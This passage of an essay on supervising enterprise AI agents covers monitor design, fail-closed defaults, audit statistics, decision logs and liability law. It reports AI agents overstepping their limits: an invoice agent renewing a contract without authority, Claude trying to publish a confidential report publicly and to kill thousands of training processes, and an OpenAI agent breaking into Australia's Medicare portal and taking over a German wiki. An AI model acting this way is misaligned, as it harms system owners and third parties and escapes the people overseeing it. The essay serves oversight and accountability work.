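A company can check fixed rules by reading and testing them. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes an enforcement point built entirely on such rules. It rewrites each request in a standard form, so that differently worded requests for the same thing look identical, and then applies the company's policy. In Fatmi's test on a single computer, the median decision took about two milliseconds. The design does not judge the agent's intent, because that would make its decisions unpredictable.

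OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew the subscription so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, but nobody authorized the agent to sign a contract.

A staff auditor would probably spot the renewal, but only after the company had signed. Staff auditors may also be reluctant to criticize a system that their managers bought. Outside examiners have less to lose, but they visit only occasionally, depend on what the company shows them, and are usually paid by the company. Each of these checks can miss problems, so it helps to give the supervisor less power in the first place.

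### Power to refuse but not to grant

An agent needs supervision because it can leak files, but a supervisor that can only refuse requests can't leak anything. If the supervisor receives only export requests that the agent's permissions and the company's fixed rules already allow, then letting a bad export through leaves the company no worse off than having no supervisor. The argument for supervising the supervisor is then much weaker.

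*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) sets a strict requirement that a model may supply evidence about an action but may not authorize a consequential one or widen its own limits, however high its confidence. Zabolotnii argues that if a model can authorize actions, no part of the system still fails safely when the model is wrong.

Auto mode and the Codex reviewer don't meet this requirement, because their approval takes the place of a person's. A company can come closer to meeting it by narrowing an agent's permissions first. If the sales agent can reach only one region's records, the supervisor can't give it the others by mistake. But someone then has to set permissions for each task, and an agent that turns out to need a second region has to wait for that person. Administrators may also grant broader permissions because they know a supervisor is watching. A harmful action that the supervisor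 misses could then do more damage than the agent could have done with narrower permissions and no supervisor.

### Rules that consent can't override

Auto mode's hard denies apply whether or not the user consents, so the classifier doesn't have to judge consent, which was the question behind most of the dangerous approvals that Anthropic examined. In an internal incident that Anthropic describes, an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Under a hard deny on such publishing, the classifier wouldn't have to work out whether the user would have minded.

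A hard deny is an instruction to a model, which still has to recognize, for example, that a site is public and that a report is confidential. Only software that doesn't consult the model can make the limit a fixed rule. OpenAI recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it should prevent. The payment system should enforce the spending limit, the code repository should refuse unsafe changes, and the network should block unapproved destinations. In OpenAI's view, a review model that flags doubtful cases should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

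Strict limits also block people who have good reasons to take a forbidden action. If they have to take it outside auto mode, the riskiest actions may get the least supervision. A company can reduce this problem by allowing exceptions that a second person approves and that expire after a set time.

### Keys, people and records

Least privilege applies to the supervisor as well. It has to see the export request, but it doesn't need the password to the customer database. In Fatmi's design, the decision point signs an approval for one exact request, and the program that performs the action accepts only that signed approval. A company could use the same arrangement with a supervising model, so that a faulty supervisor could approve a bad export but couldn't start one.

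Fatmi calls this kind of enforcement impossible to bypass and reports that no bypass attempt succeeded in testing. But the same testing gave a coverage figure of 0.9993 for normal operation, which by Fatmi's definition means that about 7 in 10,000 attempted actions ran without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults introduced deliberately during the test, but the two results are hard to reconcile, and a buyer should ask for an explanation.

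The supervisor shouldn't be able to edit its own rules or its list of trusted destinations either. Restricting what it reads is harder, but a company can often send it only selected facts, as Anthropic does with auto mode. To decide whether to allow the sales export, the supervisor needs to know that the table holds customer data from every region, but it doesn't need the customers' names.

The people around the supervisor should have separate powers too. One group can write the policy, another can run the system, and a third can audit it with read-only access. Tallam connects this to Saltzer and Schroeder's old principle of separation of privilege, under which no single party should hold a dangerous combination of powers. An administrator who wanted to send the customer table outside the company would then need someone else to change the rule, and an auditor might notice the change. A company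 with two security staff can't divide the work three ways, but it could ask someone from finance to review rule changes. Separation fails if all three groups report to an executive who wants the agents to keep running.

Auditors need records that the supervisor can't alter. The chained fingerprints described earlier expose later edits, but someone who controls the whole log might rebuild the chain, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system that other people run. OpenAI lists the minimum that the records should contain:

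- who started the task, which agent carried it out, and what the task was
- the relevant context and policy, with sensitive content removed where possible
- the action and its destination
- any approvals, and the decision
- the result and its effect

If the log records only that the export was allowed, an auditor can't tell whether it ran, how many records it contained or where they went. Fatmi's records also include the policy version and a fingerprint of the system's state at the time, so an auditor can repeat a decision under the same conditions. A model may give a different answer the second time, so the auditor also needs the original output.

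Good records create a new store of sensitive information, so Zabolotnii recommends limiting who can read them and how long the company keeps them. But Zabolotnii also treats a missing record as a runtime failure rather than paperwork to complete later, so if the system can't log its decision about an action, the action doesn't run.

### Changing the supervisor

An update can make a supervisor worse without anyone noticing, so a company should test a new version before letting it decide anything. The company can run the old and new versions on the same requests and enforce only the old version's decisions. If the versions disagree on 0.1% of a million actions, someone can review those 1,000 cases in under six hours at 20 seconds each. Reviewing disagreements is much more useful than reading random decisions, because nearly every case shows something the update changed. However, it won't catch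 mistakes that both versions make.

The company can then have the new version supervise one department's agents, wait, and add more departments if nothing goes wrong. This slows the spread of faults but also delays improvements, and a fix for a serious weakness may have to go out quickly. Staging also requires a vendor that lets customers choose their version. The CrowdStrike outage showed that customers should confirm they have this choice for every kind of update.

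For the most autonomous agents, Gartner recommends rapid rollback and circuit breakers, which stop agents automatically when a measure crosses a threshold. A circuit breaker can check the supervisor as well as the agent. If the supervisor normally approves 30 large exports a day, a fixed rule could stop all exports at 100, even if the supervisor would approve more. The rule would miss bad approvals spread over many days, and it could block legitimate exports on a busy day.

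Restoring the supervisor's old version doesn't undo what the new one approved. If the new version wrongly allowed 40 exports overnight, some agents may still be acting on those approvals. OpenAI warns that ending a task may not cancel an access token that another service has already received, and that cancelling a credential may not stop work already under way. Responders therefore need separate controls for cancelling access and stopping work, and even with both they can't recall a file that someone outside the company has downloaded.

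### When the supervisor stops working

When the supervisor is unavailable, an enforcement point can block everything (fail closed) or allow everything (fail open). Tallam favors failing closed, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which nothing happens without explicit permission. In Fatmi's test, the system denied or postponed all 200 requests during simulated timeouts and emergency stops.

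For a code repository, failing closed is usually right, because most code changes can wait. At the company whose agents attempt a million actions a day, 100 of them dangerous, a one-hour supervisor outage would cover about 42,000 attempted actions, including about four dangerous ones. If the supervisor normally catches 83% of dangerous actions, failing open would let through three or four that it would have stopped. The company should fail closed if losing an hour of its agents' work would do less harm than those three or four actions.

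One bad action can do a lot of damage. In another of Anthropic's internal incidents, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed hundreds of GPUs' worth of unfinished training work. If auto mode had been down and the system had failed open, letting actions through unchecked, an engineer might have found the damage the next morning. If the agent had sat idle instead, it would have lost one night's work. The main exception is an urgent security fix, where a delay could do more harm, but a programmer can submit the fix by hand.

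Zabolotnii gives the example of a hospital agent that prepares a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines. A working system would make the agent refresh the list and then get a qualified clinician's approval. If the checks are down and the system fails open, the patient could receive a dangerous combination of drugs. Zabolotnii acknowledges that failing closed can also cause harm by delaying care, since the patient might need the drug immediately.

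If the supervisor fails, the hospital can block the agent from preparing orders but let the clinician read the patient's record through an emergency route and order the drug by hand. The system records who used the route and why, for later review. US health-privacy rules already require hospitals to have a procedure for reaching patient records in an emergency. This fallback only works if enough staff are on duty to take over the agent's work and they still know how to do it. A hospital that has given all its ordering to agents no longer has a safe option when the supervisor fails.

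### Deadlines for escalation, override and appeal

People should be able to step in at three points. The supervisor can escalate a request to a person before deciding, someone with the authority can override a block, and anyone harmed by a decision can appeal. Each step needs a deadline, because an answer the next morning doesn't help a salesperson whose bid was due at five o'clock.

An escalated request should never be approved just because its deadline has passed. Zabolotnii's rules require a qualified reviewer who can answer within the deadline. If none is available, the system postpones or stops the action. A company can calculate whether its reviewers will keep up. If the supervisor escalates 40 requests an hour and each takes two minutes, one reviewer can handle only 30. The queue grows by ten an hour, so after three hours a new request has to wait an hour. From then on, new requests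 would miss a one-hour deadline unless the company added a reviewer or escalated less.

An approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. If the sales agent changes the recipient after the manager approves the export, the approval should lapse. In Zabolotnii's design, an approval records the versions of the request, the rules and the context, and becomes invalid if any of them changes. As a result, people sometimes have to approve nearly the same thing twice, which may tire them.

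Overrides should be quick, narrow and visible. A person who wants a blocked export shouldn't be able to override the block alone, except in an emergency, and the override should expire. OpenAI advises telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. An employee who reads "blocked because the recipient isn't a registered partner" knows to register the recipient first. Very detailed explanations could help an attacker, so the company may want to give fuller reasons to staff than to the agent.

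Overrides are also evidence about the rules. If managers override a rule in 90% of cases and the exports turn out to be harmless, the rule is probably too strict. If they override it without reading the requests, the company still has approval fatigue, now in the override process.

An appeal, unlike an override, can correct the record. The person who hears the appeal should be able to remove or annotate a mistaken alert, and shouldn't be the one who imposed the restriction. A company might promise a first answer on a lockout within four working hours and a final one within five days. Outsiders should be able to appeal too, since a supplier whose software the supervisor wrongly blocks may have no account with the company and no other way to complain.

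### What 3,000 clean reviews show

Suppose an auditor draws n decisions at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is under 0.1%, they need about 3,000 reviews with no errors. At 20 seconds each, the reviews take about 17 hours.

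Finding even a few errors raises the requirement:

| Errors found | Upper limit after 3,000 reviews | Reviews needed to show under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | about 10,500 |

The auditor has to fix the number of reviews in advance, because someone who keeps reading until the result looks good can't claim 95% confidence. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If the auditor notices only half of them, 3,000 clean reviews show an error rate below 0.2%, not 0.1%. The result applies to the period that the sample came from, so the auditor needs a new sample after an update to the supervisor. By the same calculation, if the simulated faults were a fair sample of real ones, Fatmi's 200 safe failures would show only that the system fails unsafely less than about 1.5% of the time.

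An error rate under 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 errors a day if the supervisor handles a million actions. It is also a poor measure of how well the supervisor catches dangerous actions when these are rare. Suppose 100 of the million actions were dangerous and the supervisor approved everything. A random audit of 3,000 actions would include 0.3 dangerous ones on average. About 74% of the time it would include none, and the supervisor would pass.

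Auditors are more likely to catch the supervisor's mistakes if they sample the actions where mistakes would matter most. Anthropic estimated that about 0.8% of its customers' agents' actions were irreversible, which would be 8,000 of the million. If the supervisor misses 17 dangerous actions and all of them are among these 8,000, a sample of 3,000 irreversible actions would include about six. A sample of 3,000 from everything the supervisor allowed would have only a 5% chance of including even one. But the auditor has to know which actions are irreversible, and may be relying on a model to classify them.

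Planted test cases help when dangerous actions are rare, because the auditor chooses how many to plant. If the supervisor catches all of 300 harmless imitations, its miss rate on actions of that kind is below about 1%, with the same 95% confidence. If 1 in 10,000 real actions is dangerous, fewer than about one action in a million will be dangerous and still be allowed. To show this by random sampling alone, the auditor would need to review three million actions without finding a miss, which would take nearly 17,000 hours.

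The shortcut depends on an estimate of how common real dangers are. Auditors also still need random samples to find kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

Audit results go out of date, but the supervisor's authority usually stays the same until someone changes it. Shajari and Zabolotnii both propose making that authority depend on evidence that is still valid.

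Shajari distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to present conditions. A trading agent may have passed a sound test in calm markets. When prices start to swing violently, the test remains valid but no longer supports letting the agent trade alone. The system then reduces the agent's authority, for example by lowering its limits, requiring a person's approval, or allowing it only to recommend trades. New evidence can restore that authority, but never beyond the ceiling set by the responsible person or company.

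Every change in an agent's authority gets a new number. If an order was approved under number 41, and a reduction in the agent's authority has since changed the number to 42, the enforcement point rejects the order when it leaves the queue. This prevents the agent from using an approval after the reasons for it no longer hold, as long as the system detects that conditions have changed.

In Zabolotnii's design, every mandatory check must pass before each action runs, and an unknown result counts as a failure. A weighted risk score can be more lenient. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a blocking threshold of 0.6, an action that only one signal flags, even with certainty, scores at most 0.45 and goes through. On 63 constructed cases that a coding agent's guard should have blocked, a score with these settings allowed 56, while Zabolotnii's separate checks allowed none.

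The difference came from the settings, though. Zabolotnii also proves that for yes-or-no signals, the two methods always agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any one signal is then enough to block. With a threshold that low, the score made the same decisions as the separate checks.

In a harder test, a model from another company wrote 124 cases without seeing the checks. The checks let through 35 of the 79 cases that should have failed. Zabolotnii attributes some of these misses to the test setup or to problems the checks weren't meant to catch, which leaves 16 misses in 62 cases, or about a quarter. No way of combining checks can help when none of them detects the problem.

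Both designs have been tested, but not in real work. Zabolotnii's tests use invented cases. On 72 simulated attempts to merge code, a separately written conventional system with the same information matched Zabolotnii's design exactly. Shajari tested rules such as reducing authority and rejecting old approvals in one trading prototype with a simulated broker, and doesn't claim that the results carry over to other fields.

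The idea could still be useful for supervisors, although neither author tests it on one. Suppose a supervisor has passed its planted tests and may approve customer exports alone. When the vendor replaces the supervisor's model, the old results no longer apply, so a person must approve exports until the new model passes. The company would need enough reviewers to cover each gap, which would be expensive if updates were frequent. People would also still have to choose the tests and decide what counts as passing.

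### Who may examine the supervisor from outside

A California law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 will allow only registered auditors to offer or conduct certain AI audits from 1 January 2029, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law on AI.

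An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audit's subject at the company in the previous 12 months. The audit report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, and remedies for any deficiencies. The auditor must keep the report for at least ten years. Licensed accountants in good standing can satisfy some of these requirements by following their profession's existing rules.

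Registration doesn't show that an auditor is good at testing supervisors. Applicants describe their services, certifications and procedures, and the state publishes information about them. A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier for organizations that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. Once that tier exists, a company choosing an auditor would learn more from it than from registration.

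Newsom has since ordered the state to move faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the higher tier's criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the register. Mondaq gives the register's deadline as 1 December in one place and 1 May in another. In the same order, Newsom asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether leading AI developers should have independent verifiers on site.

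Neither law requires a company to have an audit, although CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying the state can't expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". A firm that attacks a supervisor to find its weaknesses may not be conducting a covered audit unless the test concerns controls that state law requires.

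A deploying company has to set most of the terms for an outside examination of its supervisor by contract. The examiner should be able to draw a random sample from the full log, plant test cases that neither the company nor the vendor has seen, and report to the board instead of the team that runs the system. The contract should also require a new examination when the supervisor's model or rules change substantially. If the examiner comes once a year and the vendor replaces the model every three months, three out of four models will never get an outside test.

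## Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose an employee tells the sales agent to send a firm "what they need for Thursday". The agent attaches a client's whole file, including contract prices and the names and phone numbers of the client's staff. The firm stopped being a partner in spring but is still on the company's list of trusted recipients, so the supervisor allows the email. A week later, the client learns that a competitor has its prices and asks who is responsible.

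### Six parties and one leaked file

The employee could have prevented the leak by naming the document to send. But they didn't know the list was out of date, and the company had told them that a supervisor checks what the agent does.

The agent's vendor knew that its agents sometimes do more than users ask and could have trained this one to attach less or check first, but the vendor knew nothing about this client or partner.

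The supervisor's vendor probably knew that its product tends to read too much permission into vague requests. OpenAI's Trębacz and colleagues warn customers not to treat the Codex reviewer as a guarantee of security, and they don't expect this class of system ever to provide firm guarantees. Given that warning, a customer who relied on the reviewer alone can't easily claim to have been misled. But the vendor could have made the supervisor escalate whenever an attachment goes well beyond the request.

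The policy's author was best placed to fix the list, for instance by giving every entry an expiry date. But the sales department may have ended the partnership without telling anyone in security.

The security chief let a model decide which client files could leave the company, with no fixed rule as a backstop. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, had warned security chiefs in May that poorly governed AI systems can open new routes for attack through excessive access, untrusted inputs or automated actions without adequate safeguards. The chief could have required a person to approve any file containing contract prices, or tested the model with an email addressed to a former partner.

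The board never saw the email or the list. Before the company turned the supervisor on, the board could have asked what the supervisor would approve alone and how often it was wrong. In separate guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate advises large organizations to name one executive accountable for the risks from their use of AI. Naming someone settles who has to explain a leak to the client, though it doesn't prevent the leak.

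Part of the chain may also lie outside the company. If the former partner's own agent had asked for the file, the company could have changed only its half of the exchange. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organization may govern all the agents, several may agree on common rules, or there may be no common authority. With each step, the deploying company can apply fewer of the useful controls itself. The two firms may have had common rules while they were partners, but those rules probably lapsed when the partnership ended.

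### A blocked bid that nobody reports

Suppose the supervisor makes the opposite mistake. At four o'clock, an employee asks the agent to send a corrected bid to a new customer by five. The supervisor blocks the email because it contains prices and the customer's address isn't on the list. The agent tries twice more and stops. The employee is in a meeting, the deadline passes, and the company loses its chance at the contract.

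The same people could have prevented this. The policy's author could have foreseen that a new customer wouldn't be on a list of existing partners. The supervisor's vendor and the security chief both knew that some blocks would be wrong, and the chief could have arranged for someone to answer urgent requests within minutes. The employee could have sent the bid by hand if they had known about the block.

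But nobody is likely to question any of them. To sue, a person needs standing, which roughly means having suffered a harm that a court can recognize and remedy. The company can't sue itself. The employee may have lost a commission but can't show that the bid would have won. The customer may have ended up with a worse supplier and will probably never find out.

There is unlikely to be a public report either. *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, describes an outage that cut users off from both services in July 2026, but doesn't count it as harm under the monitor's framework. Software wrote the explanation for that judgment, and the OECD doesn't present it as an official view. Still, one late bid wouldn't count as harm if a worldwide outage doesn't.

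A security chief could lose their job over a leak but may never hear about a lost bid, so tightening the rules is the safer choice for them, even when it costs the company more. The Australian guidance partly addresses a related problem by advising boards to accept in advance that urgent security fixes will sometimes make internet-facing services briefly unavailable. A board could similarly decide how many hours of wrongly blocked work to tolerate each month, but the company would need to record those hours.

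### Whether anyone is responsible at all

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for a machine's wrong decision. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns follows rules its maker didn't write, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

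A supervising model usually learns before deployment, not while it works, but the point about prediction still applies. Nobody could have known that the model would allow this particular email, though they could have known it would allow some like it. A security chief who installs a supervisor with a published miss rate of 17% should expect it to allow about one in six dangerous actions, and can limit what those actions can reach. The leak also depended on an outdated list, which anyone could have checked. If there is a responsibility gap, it is narrower than Matthias suggested and covers only kinds of mistake that no test or earlier incident gave reason to expect.

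Another difficulty is that many people contribute to a wrong decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He would ask whether each person's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected the easy solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organization as a whole.

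On this test, the employee has a good excuse, because checking the list wasn't their job. The security chief doesn't have one, because they were responsible for making sure that someone checked it. The policy's author is somewhere in between, depending on what the sales department told them. But dividing the blame into percentages would be misleading, because an expiry date, an approval rule for contract prices or a clearer request would each have stopped the leak on its own. Each of the three people could therefore have prevented all of it, and none of them can use the other two as an excuse.

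When an organization does blame someone, it may blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human nearest to the failure may absorb the blame and protect the technology, even if that person had little control over it. Her cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, talk of operator error drew attention away from how the controls and automation worked.

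In the leak, the person closest to the wrong decision is the employee who wrote the vague request. If the supervisor had escalated the email, that person would be a reviewer, perhaps one working through 200 requests that day. Before disciplining the reviewer, the company should find out whether the prompt showed that the attachment contained prices, how long the reviewer had to look at it, and whether anyone had ever refused a request without getting into trouble.

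Some philosophers reply that there is no gap, because whoever delegates a decision remains responsible for it. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can be responsible for harm caused by an autonomous weapon because they command it. A company that installs an AI supervisor is in a similar position, because it chose to let a model decide and benefits from the faster work.

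This reply seems right about who owes the client an explanation and compensation. It is less useful inside the company, where people can know that the company is responsible and still not know whether to fix the list, the approval rule or the supervisor. To find out, the company still has to ask Thompson's questions about individuals. The company may also have based its choice on error rates it couldn't check, in which case the vendor should share the responsibility.

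### Which laws reach a security supervisor

Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

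The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a statement to a customer, not an access decision. But a company that told its client "the supervisor approved it" would be making much the same argument as Air Canada, and would probably lose too.

The AI Act sets detailed oversight duties, but they mostly do not cover a security supervisor. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand a system's limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, report serious incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

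Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of these includes uses in hiring, credit and policing, and safety components of critical infrastructure. Its introductory text excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity from the infrastructure category. A supervisor that judges only agents is therefore probably outside both articles, even if it can stop a lot of work.

An AI supervisor could count as high-risk if the same product also scored employees. The agent it supervises may also be high-risk, for example because it screens job applicants. Article 14 then requires that people be able to oversee the agent, and an AI supervisor may help them but can't take their place.

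Data-protection and security laws apply more directly, because they depend on what happened to the data or the service, not on which software was at fault. The leaked file contained names and phone numbers, so under the GDPR the company must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only when the risk is high.

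In sectors such as energy and health, the EU's NIS2 Directive also requires boards to approve and oversee security measures, and national laws must allow board members to be held liable. Companies in these sectors must give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A severe disruption to a service can count as significant, so a company might have to report a wrongful block that stopped a power company's work, though not one that only lost it a bid.

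The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The manufacturer remains liable for defects in the updates it controls, and it can't exclude that liability by contract. A patient injured because a defective AI supervisor blocked an urgent drug order might therefore have a claim against its vendor. If the vendor disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence, the court would presume that the product was defective.

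The directive would not cover the leaked prices or the lost bid. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. Privacy breaches and lost business are not grounds for a claim by themselves. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over negligence, but withdrew it in 2025.

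The client can still sue the company for breach of contract if their agreement required confidentiality. The company would want the supervisor's vendor to share the cost, but vendors' contracts usually prevent most of that. In 2025, the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic excluded lost profits and capped liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If a company pays $200,000 a year for a supervisor and the leak costs it $5 million, the vendor would pay at most 4% of the loss under such a cap. It would pay nothing for the lost bid, because that loss is lost profit.

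A contract's cap on liability may not hold if the supplier was grossly negligent. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the CrowdStrike outage at over $500 million, while CrowdStrike said its contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to go ahead with a claim of gross negligence.

Individuals seldom face legal consequences for making a bad access decision, but hiding one carries more legal risk. In 2022 a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, for concealing a data theft that affected 57 million people, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

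### The Medicare portal incident

None of these rules helps a victim who doesn't know anything has happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI told the government almost three months later.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a detailed timeline from documents that the government later tabled in parliament. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. This agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

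| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff find the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The prime minister's office hears about it | about 19 September | 92 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

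The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Nothing in these accounts suggests that a supervisor had approved the agent's actions, so the case is useful mainly as an example of late notice.

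OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before the agency did, and during that time the agency couldn't investigate it or fix the security hole. If the agency had kept its access logs for only 60 days, it would have lost its own record of the breach before the email arrived, leaving only OpenAI's account.

The delay also makes it harder to separate one party's failures from another's. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agency, Services Australia, had also failed to notice the break-in, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Auditors had already found the agency's handling of security incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared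 for a significant cyber incident* (2024). Still, OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days it took the news to reach the prime minister's office.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in October. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also said OpenAI had tried to work out a standard for notices, which were voluntary at the time. His account may be accurate, but it also shows the problem with leaving notice to the party that has the most to lose from it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki, only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep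 quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so.

A deadline like the GDPR's could have cut the 29 days to three, but that would have solved only part of the problem. The three days begin when a company learns of a breach, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn of this one. The GDPR's deadline also covers only personal data, which OpenAI says the agent didn't reach. Faster detection probably matters more. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to alert New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours.

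The Australian government plans to require AI companies to tell it immediately when their models go rogue, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The recommendation behind the plan is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). A parliamentary committee has proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This would depend less on a company's willingness to report itself.

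The government's review also suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit a crime if an AI model it had developed caused harm that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. This would avoid much of Matthias's problem, because prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone predicted the particular act. Any law isn't due to go to parliament until 2027. Federal police say they have received no formal report of a crime over the Medicare breach and have opened no investigation.

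These plans are aimed at AI developers, so a company whose AI supervisor leaked a client's file would still answer mainly under its contracts and data-protection law. But it would face the same questions in court about what it did to prevent the leak and whether it could prove it.

### What a decision record must hold

An investigator may have to reconstruct, months later, a decision that the supervisor made in a second or two. Tallam proposes designing each record from the start as evidence for auditors, regulators and incident responders, so that even an incomplete record limits what could have happened. For the leaked client file, a usable record would build on the minimum that OpenAI lists and hold the following:

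- The identities of the employee and the agent, any other agents in between, and what each had permission to do. This separates the employee's request from the agent's choice to attach the whole file.
- The evidence the supervisor received, including the employee's exact words and the entry on the trusted list. If the supervisor never received the attachment's contents, the fault lies partly with whoever decided what it would see.
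- The versions of the policy, the model and the model's instructions, and the date when someone last reviewed the list entry. An entry that nobody has reviewed since spring points to the company, while a mistake that first appeared after an update points to the vendor.
- The verdict and the reason for it.
- Any human approval or override, with the person's name, what the screen showed them and how long they took. Without these details, the reviewer can easily become Elish's crumple zone.

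The stated reason is the least reliable of these. When auto mode's quick first stage lets a leak through, it leaves no explanation. When a model does write a reason, that reason may not be what led to the verdict. The evidence and versions are more useful because an investigator can use them to rerun the case many times and count how often the supervisor allows the email. If it allows the email in 95 of 100 runs, the company had a predictable weakness that testing could have found. If it allows the email in 2 of 100, bad luck played a larger part. The investigator can do this only while the vendor still offers that version of the model.

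When the supervising system blocks a request, the record should also include the task that was waiting and its deadline. Otherwise the log shows only "denied", and nobody can tell a block that lost the company a bid from one that stopped a leak. The employee could add the consequences afterwards so that the board can count them.

The company should keep its own copy of these records. In February 2026, OpenAI lost some of its customers' audit-log entries because of a fault in its systems. Its cloud provider had no detailed history of the changes, so OpenAI could only partly restore the entries. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping records would have covered the 83 days before OpenAI's email to Services Australia, but a client may not discover a leak for a year or more. The company should keep records of exports and other irreversible actions for at least as long as the client has to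 bring a claim.
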